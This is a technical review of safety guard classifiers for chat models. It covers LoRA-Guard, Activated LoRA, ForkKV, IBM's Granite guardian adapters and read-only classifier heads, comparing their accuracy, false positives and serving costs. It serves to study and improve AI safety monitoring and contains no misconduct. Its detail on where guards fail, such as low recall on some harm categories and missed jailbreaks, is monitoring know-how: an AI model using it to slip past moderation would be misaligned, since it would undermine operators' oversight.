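Elesedy and colleagues trained the guards on BeaverTails-30k, a collection of 30,207 prompts with replies from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Crowd workers marked each pair with all the harm categories that applied, out of 14 ranging from animal abuse to terrorism, and a pair counts as harmful if it has at least one mark. Some pairs occur more than once with different labels from different workers, so even an ideal classifier would not get a perfect score.

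The loss gives equal weight to the overall verdict and to the categories:

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_{\text{unsafe}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{14}\sum_{c=1}^{14}\ell_c.$$

Each term is a binary cross-entropy, which is large when the guard gives the correct label a low probability. A single category has a weight of 1/28. Within each term, the researchers multiplied the loss on harmful examples by the ratio of safe to harmful examples, so that both classes counted equally.

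With this weighting, an ideal classifier gives a score of 0.5 to a text that is equally typical of the harmful and the safe training examples. If 1% of prompts in real traffic are harmful, such a text has only about a 1% chance of being harmful. An operator who keeps the paper's threshold of 0.5 should therefore expect to flag many items that are probably safe.

The remaining settings are conventional. The scaling constant $\alpha$ is 64, twice the rank, and the learning rate is $3 \times 10^{-4}$ with batches of 32 examples. The researchers trained for 30 passes over the data, although far fewer were enough, and kept the version with the highest AUPRC on separate validation data. They repeated each run with three random seeds and report the median.

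### Results on BeaverTails

The two versions of the paper use different models and training data. The second version tests adapters on three Llama 3 chat models and gives these results for the 3,021 test pairs of BeaverTails-30k:

| Guard | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard on Llama-3.2-1B | .94 | .88 | .85 | .16 | 3 million |
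| LoRA-Guard on Llama-3.2-3B | .95 | .91 | .82 | .11 | 9 million |
| LoRA-Guard on Llama-3.1-8B | .95 | .89 | .88 | .15 | 14 million |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | .88 | .95 | .49 | .03 | 1 billion |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | .89 | .95 | .52 | .03 | 8 billion |

At these thresholds, Llama Guard 3 flags 3% of the safe pairs and misses about half of the harmful ones, while LoRA-Guard flags 11% to 16% of the safe pairs and misses 12% to 18% of the harmful ones. Some of this difference comes from the choice of threshold. LoRA-Guard's higher AUPRC does not depend on the threshold, but it may partly reflect training data, because LoRA-Guard was trained on BeaverTails and Llama Guard 3 was not, apart from a possible overlap that Elesedy and colleagues mention.

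A better comparison is with an older 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 2 that Meta had fully fine-tuned on BeaverTails-30k. It had an F1 score of .85 and a false positive rate of .10, while LoRA-Guard's F1 scores were .86 to .88. The data splits differed, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the adapters match full fine-tuning on familiar data. They do not support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that LoRA-Guard outperforms existing guards.

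A larger chat model brought little benefit. The 1-billion-parameter model's AUPRC was within .01 of the 8-billion model's. Random variation between runs was much larger. Across three seeds, the 3-billion model's recall varied by .15 and its false positive rate by .10.

The guard identifies some categories much better than others. For all three chat models, its AUPRC was .87 on privacy violations and .84 to .86 on violence, but only .27 to .32 on terrorism and organised crime and .17 to .24 on misinformation about ethics, law and safety. Random guessing gives a lower AUPRC on rare categories, which may explain part of the gap. The overall verdict is far more reliable than most of the category labels, so the category outputs alone are a poor basis for treating terrorism differently from insults.

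### Results on other data

OpenAI's moderation set contains 1,680 prompts without replies. Elesedy and colleagues dropped the prompts with ambiguous labels and tested the same guards on the rest, without further training. The guards had an AUPRC of .85 to .86, recall of .51 to .56 and a false positive rate of .47 to .52. Both Llama Guard 3 models did better. The smaller had an AUPRC of .88 and a false positive rate of .34, and the larger had .94 and .17. Recall was about .80 for both.

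The researchers attribute the false positives to BeaverTails, whose labellers had a low bar for calling something unsafe, and suggest training on a custom dataset. But a low bar should also make the guard catch more harmful prompts, and recall was about 30 points lower than on BeaverTails. The drop may be partly because the test prompts had no replies, while every training example had one.

The reported false positive rates also do not fit the other columns of the same table. If a share $\pi$ of the items is harmful, precision $P$ and recall $R$ determine the false positive rate:

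$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{R(1-P)}{P}.$$

The figures for both Llama Guard models imply that about 61% of the prompts are harmful, while those for all three LoRA-Guard models imply about 82%, although the test set is supposed to be the same. Medians over three seeds can come from different runs, so they need not match exactly, but the smallest model's precision varied by only .01 between runs, too little to explain the gap. The BeaverTails and ToxicChat results show no such conflict under the same check.

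If 61% of the test prompts are harmful and the precision and recall are correct, LoRA-Guard's false positive rate was about .17 to .19, close to that of the larger Llama Guard. If 82% are harmful, guessing would give an AUPRC of .82, so a score of .85 is barely better than chance. The published range of .47 to .52 is therefore weak evidence about how many safe prompts the guard would flag.

The third test set, ToxicChat, consists of real conversations from an online demo of the chat model Vicuna. About 7% of them are toxic. LoRA-Guard's AUPRC fell to between .30 and .40. Its false positive rate was low, at .03 to .07, but it caught only about 40% of the toxic items. Llama Guard 3 did no better, scoring .17 and .32, while OpenAI's commercial moderation service reached .63. Guessing would give about .07, so these scores are poor but well above chance.

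Elesedy and colleagues suspect that ToxicChat differs too much from BeaverTails. They expect Llama Guard 3's training data to resemble BeaverTails, so that model may struggle for the same reason. They also tested two other explanations. Many ToxicChat items pair an unsafe prompt with a refusal, which a guard that judges the reply could reasonably call safe, but scoring the prompts alone helped only a little. Removing the explicit jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, did not help.

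The first version of the paper supports their explanation. In it, Elesedy and colleagues added adapters to TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, and trained them on ToxicChat's own training examples. The guard reached an AUPRC of .88 on ToxicChat, with recall of .90 and precision of .69. A fully fine-tuned Llama Guard reached .81, and ToxicChat-T5-large, a specialised classifier, reached .89. The two versions of the paper use different models, but a small, older model with adapters trained on ToxicChat scored more than twice as high as the newer models without that training data.

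Labelled examples from the service's own traffic therefore seem more important than the choice of base model. Storing several guards takes little space, since the adapters are only about 7 to 27 megabytes at 16 bits per number. But every new policy needs its own training run, because the harm categories are fixed in the guard head. Llama Guard, by contrast, takes its list of categories from the prompt, so an operator can in principle edit the list without retraining. Like a classifier on hidden states, the adapters work with only one chat model, and the developer must have that model's weights.

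### What the adapters add to a plain classifier head

In an ablation in the appendix of the second version, Elesedy and colleagues leave out the adapters and train only the guard head. This reduces the parameters added to the 8-billion-parameter model from 13.6 million to under 60,000. AUPRC falls only slightly, from .94–.95 to .91–.93, but the false positive rate rises much more, from .11–.16 to .30–.38.

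But recall rises too, to .91 for all three models. At a threshold of 0.5, the plain heads flag more items, both harmful and harmless. A higher threshold would lower both their recall and their false positive rate, so the two rates in the paper overstate what the adapters contribute.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. If the scores of harmful pairs and safe pairs follow bell curves of equal width, the plain head's recall and false positive rate determine the distance between the curves. That distance gives the head's false positive rate at any other recall.

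| Chat model | Recall with adapters | False positive rate with adapters | Head alone, as reported | Head alone, estimated at the same recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | .85 | .16 | .38 | .27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | .82 | .11 | .33 | .19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .88 | .15 | .30 | .25 |

On this estimate, the threshold accounts for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and at equal recall the adapters still give a useful reduction in false positives of about 40%. The estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curves. Reporting both systems at the same recall would have made the estimate unnecessary. The researchers also trained the heads on a single processor without accumulating gradients over several batches, so the heads may have had a smaller batch size than the adapters.

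The choice between the two designs depends on whether this improvement justifies a second pass through the model, which a plain head can avoid.

In the same appendix, Elesedy and colleagues tested chat models as guards without training them for moderation. They showed each model a pair and asked whether the text described harmful behaviour. The 3-billion-parameter model flagged almost everything, including 99% of the safe pairs. The 8-billion-parameter model flagged 77% of the harmful pairs and 71% of the safe ones. The researchers counted answers that were neither yes nor no as unsafe, but counting them as safe did not help much. A linear layer on the same models' hidden states reached an AUPRC above .90, so the models had represented the difference between harmful and safe text even though their answers did not reflect it.

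### LoRA against full fine-tuning

A low-rank update can change the model in fewer ways than full fine-tuning can, which might limit the accuracy of a guard built with one. LoRA-Guard's results do not show whether it does, because the fully fine-tuned competitors started from other models and used other data or other splits. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison that isolates the effect of the low-rank restriction on safety classification, though it does not cover switching or generated replies.

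The researchers used two models from the Ettin family, each with 400 million parameters and pretrained on the same data. One is a decoder, in which each position uses only earlier text, as in a chat model. The other is an encoder, in which each position uses the whole text. The researchers trained each model on 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0, a collection with human safety labels, either by updating all 396 million weights or by training adapters in every linear layer (8.1 million parameters in total). They measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall on unsafe prompts and recall on safe ones.

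| Model and output | Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, classification head | Preset | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| Encoder, classification head | Tuned | 84.4% | 84.1% |
| Decoder, classification head | Preset | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| Decoder, one-word verdict | Preset | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | Preset | 82.7% | 82.6% |

Each figure is an average over 15 random seeds, or nine where the model also wrote a reason. With learning rates taken from earlier research, full fine-tuning led by two to three points whenever the models trained on the label alone. Alderete and colleagues then searched for the best learning rate for each method on the encoder, and the lead disappeared, leaving a difference well within the two-point margin they had set in advance for treating the methods as equivalent.

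LoRA was much more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. On validation data, LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its preset rate than at its best rate, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower. Tuning the rate also reduced the standard deviation between LoRA runs with different seeds from 1.99 to 0.65 points.

Elesedy and colleagues describe no learning-rate search, and their results varied widely between random seeds, which may mean the rate was poorly chosen. The learning rates in the two papers are not directly comparable because the Ettin adapters multiply their update by 16 and LoRA-Guard's by 2. LoRA-Guard may also have adapted too few matrices. Alderete and colleagues cite a study by Dettmers and colleagues in which adapters on only the query and value projections of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model performed worse than full fine-tuning, while adapters on every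 linear layer matched it.

The type of model made a larger difference than the training method. A fully fine-tuned encoder beat a LoRA-adapted decoder of the same size by 6.6 points. The developer of a separate guard can choose an encoder, but a guard inside a chat model has to use the chat model's decoder. That decoder is usually many times larger than a small guard, which could outweigh the disadvantage, but the researchers did not test this. They also tuned the learning rate only for the encoder, so it remains unproven that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on a decoder that learns only the labels.

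### Training the guard to give a reason

The most useful result for a decoder-based guard comes from adding reasons to the training examples. Alderete and colleagues had a larger model write a one-sentence reason for each label, then trained the decoder to produce the verdict followed by the reason. LoRA's balanced accuracy rose by 4.0 points, and it no longer trailed full fine-tuning. Because the verdict comes first, the generated reason cannot influence it. An operator could therefore stop the guard after the first word and keep the benefit with no extra computation per request.

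A good part of the gain from adding reasons depends on reasons that fit the particular prompt. A longer target alone did not help, since following every verdict with the same fixed sentence gave an accuracy of 78.2%, slightly below that of the verdict alone. Reasons taken from other prompts with the same label gave 81.1%, and reasons taken regardless of the label gave 80.3%. The four-point gain may be an overestimate, because the verdict-only model improved by 1.67 points when trained at half the learning rate, and the researchers did not retrain the version with reasons at that rate.

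### Trained guards on unfamiliar prompts

Alderete and colleagues also found that their trained models were weak on unfamiliar data, as LoRA-Guard had been. They compared these models with Ministral 3 8B Instruct, a chat model about 20 times larger that was given instructions but no safety-classification training. On Aegis 2.0, it scored between 76.8% and 78.9%, depending on the form of its answer, and every trained model scored higher than it did when it answered in one word.

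But the prompted model did better on OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that look harmful. The trained models flagged 27% to 66% of these prompts, compared with 2% to 3% for the prompted model. The prompted model's one-word verdict also caught 94.7% of the truly toxic prompts in the same benchmark, so it was not simply lenient. It also did better on WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic prompts that includes adversarial rewrites, with a balanced accuracy of 73.2% to 77.9%, compared with 54.5% to 69.6% for the trained models.

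With full fine-tuning, the encoder still flagged 27.1% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, compared with 37.9% for the LoRA encoder, both at preset learning rates. Changing the threshold would not have been enough either. When the researchers set the thresholds of the models with classification heads to match the prompted model's recall, those models still flagged 11 to 33 times as many harmless OR-Bench prompts as the prompted model did. Training with reasons reduced the share of harmless prompts that the LoRA decoder flagged from 66.0% to 29.1%, although that share varied widely between seeds.

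The prompted Ministral model worked well as a guard, unlike the untrained Llama models in LoRA-Guard's appendix, but it is newer and judged single prompts instead of prompts with replies. Its results suggest that a capable chat model with suitable instructions may already be a usable guard without adapters, at least for unusual prompts. Adapters trained on a narrow dataset could even worsen its judgement of those prompts. Neither paper compares one large chat model with and without adapters, which would be needed to test this.

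### Later uses of LoRA in guards

Several later guards use LoRA to train a separate model with less compute, and do not switch the adapter off to chat. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) presents Roblox Guard 1.0, a rank-16 adaptation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. LoRA-Guard uses the same chat model, but Roblox Guard runs as a separate guard. It was trained on more than 384,000 examples with varying policies so that it can follow a policy given in the prompt. *IndicGuard* (2026) adapts Google's Gemma-3 for Indian languages and lists its 23 harm categories in the prompt.

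An operator could in principle leave such adapters unmerged and use the frozen base model for chat. This would combine LoRA-Guard's small memory overhead with policies that the operator can edit. However, the guard would have to process the policy along with every conversation, which would make each moderation pass longer.

Krishna and colleagues use a guard of this kind as a baseline in their tests of side networks. They train rank-32 adapters on the base model, put an instruction before the text and have the model answer "Yes" or "No". They class it as a separate guardrail, even though it shares the base model's weights, because the instruction and the active adapters change the base model's computation.

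*CLEAR* (2026) scales the adapters' effect continuously instead of switching them on or off. Its adapted layers compute $Wh + g\,\Delta W h$, where $h$ is the layer's input, $\Delta W$ is the low-rank update and $g$ is a number between 0 and 1. The system first processes the prompt with the adapters off and estimates its risk from the hidden states. It then uses that estimate as $g$ in every adapted layer while it writes the reply, whereas LoRA-Guard always has $g = 0$ during generation. *CLEAR*'s adapters are meant to change the reply to a risky prompt. A harmless prompt gets exactly the original model's reply only if its estimated risk is exactly zero or the change is too small to affect any token.

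## The second pass through the model and how to avoid it

A LoRA-Guard check takes about as much computation as a check by a separate guard the size of the chat model, even though LoRA-Guard's adapters are small. A transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so checking a 4,000-token conversation with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 64 trillion operations. The adapters account for about 0.1 trillion of these. Almost all the rest repeat what the base model did when it read the prompt and wrote the reply.

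### Why an ordinary adapter cannot use the cache

The base model's KV cache holds much of that work, but the cached entries are wrong for an ordinary LoRA guard. For a token with layer input $u$, the base model stores the key $W^K u$. If the adapter changes the key matrix by $\Delta^K$, the guard's key is $(W^K + \Delta^K)u$ instead. Adapting the value matrix causes the same problem.

Adapting only the query matrices would leave only the first layer's cache reusable. A changed query changes the token's attention weights and therefore its hidden state, from which the next layer computes its keys and values. Greenewald and colleagues point out that the server must therefore pass the entire input through every layer again, including the parts that have no adapters. State-space models, which keep a running state instead of a cache, have the same problem.

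The base model cannot use the guard's cache, so if the guard checks a prompt before the base model answers it, the server processes the prompt twice.

### Activated LoRA

Activated LoRA, by Greenewald and colleagues at IBM, solves this by switching the adapter on partway through the text. The switch setting therefore depends on a token's position, whereas LoRA-Guard applies one setting to every token in a pass.

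The base model first processes the conversation as usual and fills its cache. To start a check, the server appends a short invocation sequence, typically three or four tokens that open a new turn and name the task. Let $t_{\text{invoke}}$ be the position where the adapter switches on. The key of token $i$ is then

$$k_i = \begin{cases} W^K u_i & \text{if } i < t_{\text{invoke}}, \\ (W^K + \Delta^K)\,u_i & \text{if } i \ge t_{\text{invoke}}, \end{cases}$$

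and the same rule applies to queries and values. With the adapter on, the model reads the rest of the invocation sequence and writes its verdict, which can be a single letter for "yes" or "no".

Greenewald and colleagues prove that every internal state before $t_{\text{invoke}}$ equals the base model's. The adapted and base models start from the same token embeddings. If their inputs to a layer agree for all tokens before $t_{\text{invoke}}$, so do the queries, keys and values, because both models apply the same weights to those tokens. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the adapted tokens cannot influence the earlier ones. The layer's outputs before $t_{\text{invoke}}$ therefore agree too, and since these are the inputs to the next layer, the same argument applies there.

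A developer cannot take an existing LoRA guard and switch it on only after the conversation, because it was trained to classify using keys and values computed with the adapter on throughout the conversation. Activated LoRA needs its own training run, with the adapter off for the conversation tokens.

An Activated LoRA guard's instructions must also come after the text they apply to, so the guard can reuse the cache of the conversation but has to process the moderation policy each time. An ordinary guard can put a long policy first and reuse its cache of the policy for every conversation, but it has to process each conversation in full. A 500-token policy would raise the number of new tokens in an Activated LoRA guard's check from about 20 to 520, which is still far below 4,000.

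### What the two paths can share

The simplest use of the guard is to check a finished reply. The base model has already cached the prompt and nearly all of the reply, so the guard has to process only the invocation sequence and its own verdict.

The guard can also check a prompt before generation. The server processes the prompt with the original weights and runs the check, and the base model then writes its reply from the same cache. If the guard blocks the prompt, the server has processed only the prompt and a few extra tokens. Several adapters can read one cache, for example to look for jailbreaks, harmful content and unsupported claims in the same exchange. This last use saves the most, because each ordinary LoRA adapter would need its own full pass and cache.

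Sharing stops at $t_{\text{invoke}}$. If the server checks a prompt and then lets the base model continue after the verdict, the base model will attend to keys and values computed with the adapted weights, and its reply could differ from the one it would have written without moderation. Greenewald and colleagues say that if the base model needs tokens processed with the adapted weights, the server should process them again with the original weights, which takes little compute because verdicts are short.

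That repairs the cache but leaves the verdict in the context, where it can still influence the reply. To keep the reply unchanged, the server has to discard everything from the start of the invocation sequence onward and resume from the last token of the conversation. It has to do the same after checking a reply, before the user's next turn.

### The saving for a 4,000-token conversation

Suppose the base model has cached $T_{\text{cache}}$ tokens and the guard adds a much smaller number, $T_{\text{new}}$. Greenewald and colleagues show that producing the guard's first output token takes on the order of $T_{\text{cache}}T_{\text{new}}$ operations with Activated LoRA and $(T_{\text{cache}}+T_{\text{new}})^2$ with ordinary LoRA. With 4,000 cached tokens and 20 new ones, these expressions equal 80,000 and about 16.2 million, which differ by a factor of 202.

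These expressions leave out constant factors and treat the size of the model as fixed. For Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits per number, a more detailed count gives:

| | Ordinary LoRA | Activated LoRA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that pass through the layers | 4,020 | 20 | 201 |
| Query-key comparisons per attention head | 8.1 million | 80,210 | 101 |
| Additional KV cache | 527 MB | 2.6 MB | 201 |

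The ratio for attention is 101 instead of 202 because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, which halves the attention work in the full pass. At this length, however, multiplying by the weight matrices takes far more arithmetic than comparing queries with keys, so the overall saving is a little under 200 times.

For five checks on the same conversation, ordinary LoRA would need about 2.6 gigabytes of additional cache and Activated LoRA about 13 megabytes.

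### Measured speed-ups

The measured gains are smaller. Greenewald and colleagues modified vLLM, a widely used serving engine, and timed seven models with up to 14 billion parameters. The base model wrote a 256-token answer, then either one or five adapters each wrote a 16-token evaluation.

Activated LoRA made the evaluation step two to seven times faster for 250-token prompts. For the longest prompts, the step was more than 20 times faster with most models, and up to 35 times faster. The whole sequence sped up less, because the base model takes just as long to write its 256 tokens with either kind of adapter.

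Part of the gap between 35 and 200 probably comes from generating the output. The processor has to read all the model's weights from memory for each token it generates, so it reads them about 16 times in a 16-token evaluation with either method. A moderation verdict needs only one token, so it should benefit more from skipping the prefill than these evaluations did.

*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) reports later measurements from a fuller vLLM implementation. vLLM stores the KV cache in blocks and finds reusable ones by a hash, a short code computed from a block's tokens and everything before them. The hash normally includes the adapter's identity, so that no adapter can reuse another model's cache. Li and colleagues leave the identity out for tokens before the invocation, so the base model and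 all its Activated LoRA adapters can reuse the same blocks. A mask then applies each adapter only after its own invocation point, so requests with different invocation points can run in one batch.

The tests used models with 8, 70 and 123 billion parameters. For prompts of 65,000 tokens, the evaluation was up to 58 times faster than with ordinary LoRA, and its first token arrived more than 100 times sooner. The 58-fold figure covers only the adapter's own request, from joining the queue to the last of its 16 tokens, and excludes the base model's reply, although the abstract calls it an end-to-end reduction. For prompts of 1,024 tokens, the adapter's cache hit rate was 84%, compared with 0% for ordinary LoRA.

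The adapters in both studies had random weights, and Li and colleagues also used random prompts. This is reasonable for measuring speed, which does not depend on the weights' values, but the timings are not evidence of accuracy.

### How moderation slows generation

A moderation path can delay the reply even if it doesn't change any of the words. When it runs on the same server as the path that generates the reply, the two compete for memory and processing steps.

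In Li and colleagues' setup, an 80-gigabyte processor running the 8-billion-parameter model has room for 351,104 tokens of KV cache, enough for 87 conversations of 4,000 tokens. If an ordinary LoRA guard checked all of them at once, each would need a second cache of 4,020 tokens, and only 43 conversations would fit. Activated LoRA would add only 20 tokens to each, so all 87 would still fit. Real checks are brief and rarely coincide, so the usual loss would be smaller. But when the cache is full, a guard's blocks can displace a cached conversation that the base model would have reused on the user's next turn, and the server then has to process that conversation again.

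The paths also compete for computation. Serving engines process many requests in each step, so dozens of replies can each gain a token at once. A long prefill would delay the other replies, so vLLM splits it into chunks and runs them alongside those replies' tokens. Each chunk still takes up time in its step.

In Li and colleagues' timings, requests using ordinary LoRA began to wait much longer in the queue at prompt lengths as short as 512 tokens, while waiting times with Activated LoRA stayed flat. In another test, five adapters evaluated a reply before the base model wrote again. The base model's second request used no adapter, but it waited much longer in the queue when the evaluations had used ordinary LoRA. Slow checks therefore delay every user of the server, including those whose messages are not being checked.

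Activated LoRA's advantage also depends on free memory. When requests arrived at random intervals, the advantage first grew with the arrival rate and then levelled off. With longer texts it shrank again at high rates, because new requests overwrote the cached conversations before the adapters could reuse them. To get the full saving, an operator has to run each check soon after the reply, on the machine that holds the conversation's cache.

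Moving an ordinary LoRA guard to another machine would stop it from competing with generation, but that machine would need its own copy of the base model's weights. The operator would then lose the memory saving that made adapters attractive.

### Sharing part of the cache with ordinary adapters

*ForkKV* (Wang, Ren and Gui, 2026) takes a different approach that works with ordinary LoRA adapters. An adapted key or value is the sum of $Wu$ and $\frac{\alpha}{r}ABu$. ForkKV stores $Wu$ once for all adapters. For each adapter it stores only the $r$ numbers in $Bu$, which it multiplies by $A$ when computing attention. At rank 16, with 1,024 numbers in each token's key, $Bu$ is 64 times smaller than $Wu$. Wang and colleagues calculate that 16 adapters reading the same 32,000-token text with Llama3-8B would need about 5 gigabytes of cache instead of 64.

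The result is approximate because the adapters change the hidden states. Beyond the first layer, each adapter has a slightly different $u$, so the shared $Wu$ cannot be exactly right for all of them. Across three models and two tasks, answering questions and calling software tools, ForkKV lowered the F1 score by 0.71 points on average and 1.60 at most. Wang and colleagues also let adapters reuse each other's caches without correction, which lowered the score by 5.40 points on average. The loss varied widely. On tool calls, Llama3-8B fell from 39.77 to 17.82, while Qwen2.5-14B lost less than a point.

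The tests used eight workflows of cooperating agents, each agent with its own adapter. With ordinary caching, throughput fell by about 90% as the number of workflows rose from one to eight, because the separate caches filled the memory. ForkKV completed 1.25 to 3.04 times as many tasks per second as standard engines with agents working in sequence, and 1.68 to 2.60 times as many with agents working in parallel. ForkKV was slower than the standard engines with only four sequential workflows, because memory was plentiful and rebuilding the keys and values took extra work.

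Wang and colleagues did not test ForkKV on moderation, where it would probably help less. The cache does not store the hidden states needed to compute $Bu$, so an adapter applied to a conversation for the first time would still have to process all of it. Agents can reuse the results of that first pass because they return to the same long text many times, but a guard may check a reply only once.

ForkKV could also weaken the guarantee that moderation leaves the text unchanged. It looks up the shared part of the cache by tokens alone, regardless of which adapter computed it. If the guard processed a prompt first, the base model could reuse keys and values that the guard's adapter had altered. A moderation system built on ForkKV would have to let only the base model write to the shared cache. Activated LoRA doesn't need this precaution, because both paths compute identical states for the shared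 tokens.

### Accuracy and rank

Activated LoRA is faster than an ordinary adapter but less flexible. An ordinary adapter can change how the model encodes each token of a conversation, making signs of harm easier to detect when the model gives its verdict. An Activated LoRA adapter must use the keys and values that the base model computed for writing, and can only learn better ways to search them. Greenewald and colleagues found that it sometimes needs a higher rank for this reason, though never more than 32 in their experiments. Starting the adapter at the invocation sequence also helps, because the adapted weights can then gather information over a few tokens before the verdict.

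Greenewald and colleagues compared the two methods on seven tasks with four models, trying 20 combinations of rank and learning rate for each adapter. Ordinary LoRA scored 0.6 points higher on average, and the median difference was zero. A statistical test found no significant difference, so they conclude that accuracy is comparable.

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Individual results ranged from 37 points in favour of Activated LoRA to 51 points against it, and some test sets had only 11 or 18 questions. If the 28 pairs of scores are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference extends about six points in either direction. The experiment rules out a large average loss but could easily miss one of three or four points. Activated LoRA scored 3 to 15 points higher with all four models on the task closest to moderation, which was sorting hateful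 posts in Bengali by type.

The most relevant result comes from a jailbreak detector for IBM's Granite 3.2 8B model. Greenewald and colleagues trained one adapter of each kind at rank 32 and tested them on 3,282 prompts from datasets they had not used in training.

| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | .943 | .898 | .011 |
| Activated LoRA | .925 | .863 | .013 |

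The paper describes this as very little difference, but the Activated LoRA detector missed 13.7% of the jailbreaks and the ordinary one 10.2%, about a third more misses. Judging by the figures, about half of the prompts were jailbreaks, so the Activated LoRA detector missed nearly 60 more attacks. Chance in the choice of test prompts probably doesn't explain a gap that large, although another training run might give a different one. The Activated LoRA detector raised only about three more false alarms. Both detectors may raise false alarms more often on real traffic, because the harmless test prompts came from a general collection of instructions and weren't chosen to look dangerous.

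Activated LoRA matched or outperformed ordinary LoRA at estimating the model's confidence and at judging whether a set of documents contained the answer to a question. Its weaker result on jailbreaks may therefore be specific to that task or to that pair of training runs.

### Moderation adapters that IBM has released

IBM has published an Activated LoRA jailbreak detector for the same Granite model. According to the card for the *Granite 3.2 8B Instruct* adapter, it is an experiment, and IBM neither commits to supporting it nor guarantees its performance.

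IBM's later *Granite Guardian Library* is broader, with four adapters. Guardian Core, the closest to LoRA-Guard, checks prompts and replies for harm, jailbreaking, violence, sexual content, social bias and several other risks. Another adapter, Policy Guardrails, takes a policy written by the operator and decides whether a text complies with it, violates it or is too ambiguous to judge. The operator can therefore change the policy without training a new adapter, which LoRA-Guard's fixed categories do not allow.

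In May 2026, IBM released versions of its Granite 4.1 models with 12 such adapters built in, including Guardian Core. According to IBM's *granite switch 4.1 8b preview*, the application selects an adapter by inserting a control token into the text. A small additional attention layer detects the token and determines which adapter all later layers apply at each position. Every adapter reads the base model's cache and never another adapter's. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* presents this as a way to run safety checks without a separate guard model while keeping the base model unchanged and available.

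Some adapters in the collection may not reuse the cache. The library's card describes Guardian Core for an earlier, smaller Granite model as an ordinary LoRA adapter, and IBM's tool for assembling the combined models accepts both kinds but gives Activated LoRA priority. An operator should check which kind a model contains, because an ordinary adapter requires the second pass.

Neither the announcement nor the two cards give an accuracy for Guardian Core. The announcement reports that another adapter, which checks whether a reply follows its instructions, raised a 3-billion-parameter model's balanced accuracy from 51% to 84%. The nearest safety figure is for IBM's separate guard model, Granite Guardian 4.1 8B. Ollama, a service for running open models, lists its F1 score as 0.79 on safety datasets outside its training data, slightly below the previous version's 0.81. Granite Guardian 4.1 has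 its own weights and can encode every token of a conversation differently from the base model, so its score is a poor guide to the accuracy of an adapter restricted to the base model's cache.

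## Classifier heads and side networks that only read the generator's states

Activated LoRA still has to pass a few extra tokens through the model for each check. A read-only head needs no extra tokens, because it scores hidden states that the base model computes anyway while it reads the prompt and writes the reply. The simplest version is the linear head,

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is a hidden state, $w$ is a vector of learned weights of the same length, $b$ is a learned constant and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. Hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 numbers, so a linear head on that model has 3,585 parameters and takes about 7,000 arithmetic operations. The base model takes about 14 billion for every token.

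### What freezing the base model guarantees

The base model computes its hidden state $h$ before the head computes the score $s$, and it selects the next token from $h$ without using $s$. Training the head changes only the head's own parameters, $w$ and $b$. With the same prompt and the same random draws during sampling, the base model therefore generates the same text whether or not the head is attached. LoRA-Guard also leaves the text unchanged, but only if the serving system switches its adapters off during chat, a step that a read-only head doesn't need.

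The guarantee covers the words up to the gate, not speed. It also means that only the classifier can be adjusted. A linear head measures how far a hidden state lies along one direction, so it works well only if the base model already separates harmful from harmless text along one direction.

Even a linear head takes some care to initialize. *HaloGuard 2.0* puts one on a separate guard model, whose final hidden states have 1,024 entries with a typical size of about 4.2. Random starting weights of the usual size, 0.02, would give logits with a standard deviation of about $0.02 \times 4.2 \times \sqrt{1024} \approx 2.7$, so the untrained head would already give many texts scores far from 0.5, often in the wrong direction. The developers start the weights at zero, so every text scores 0.5 before training.

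### Apple's Disentangled Safety Adapters

Krishna and colleagues, who work at Apple, compared a linear head with two more complex read-only designs on the same frozen models.

Their linear probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state from a single layer. They trained a probe on each of several layers (seven for Qwen2.5-7B) and kept the one that did best on validation data. The probe cannot compare one part of a text with another, so it depends on the base model to have already gathered the relevant information in that hidden state.

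The second design reads every layer. A stack of small feed-forward blocks runs beside the base model. Each block compresses its input to 32 numbers, applies a non-linear function and expands the result. For Qwen2.5-7B, the reported operation count matches two blocks beside each of the 28 layers. The blocks can combine information from different layers, but they have no attention of their own, so they process each token position separately.

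The third design, a ladder side network, is a smaller copy of the base model, with hidden states one-sixteenth as wide and half as many attention heads. At every layer it also takes in the base model's hidden states. Because it has its own attention, it can collect evidence from earlier in the text that the base model does not need for generating text.

Because a side network this small needs good initial weights, Krishna and colleagues first trained it to imitate the base model's next-token predictions on up to five billion tokens of general text and then on 500,000 instruction examples. This took one and a half to two days on eight A100 processors. Training a classifier afterwards usually took two to three hours for a 7-billion-parameter base model. The researchers trained all three designs for up to 20 passes through the labelled examples, stopping early when the validation loss no longer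 improved.

### Why the prompt contains no moderation instruction

A separate guard model usually gets an instruction with the text, such as a question asking whether the prompt is harmful. Before each conversation, *HaloGuard 2.0* places a paragraph defining safe and unsafe replies and a list of 27 categories. This helps because the definition can influence every later hidden state.

A read-only head cannot use this method, because an instruction placed before the user's prompt would change the hidden states from which the base model generates its reply. The reply could then change even with the same weights. Krishna and colleagues therefore gave the base model only the ordinary chat format, and the classifiers had to learn the task entirely from labels.

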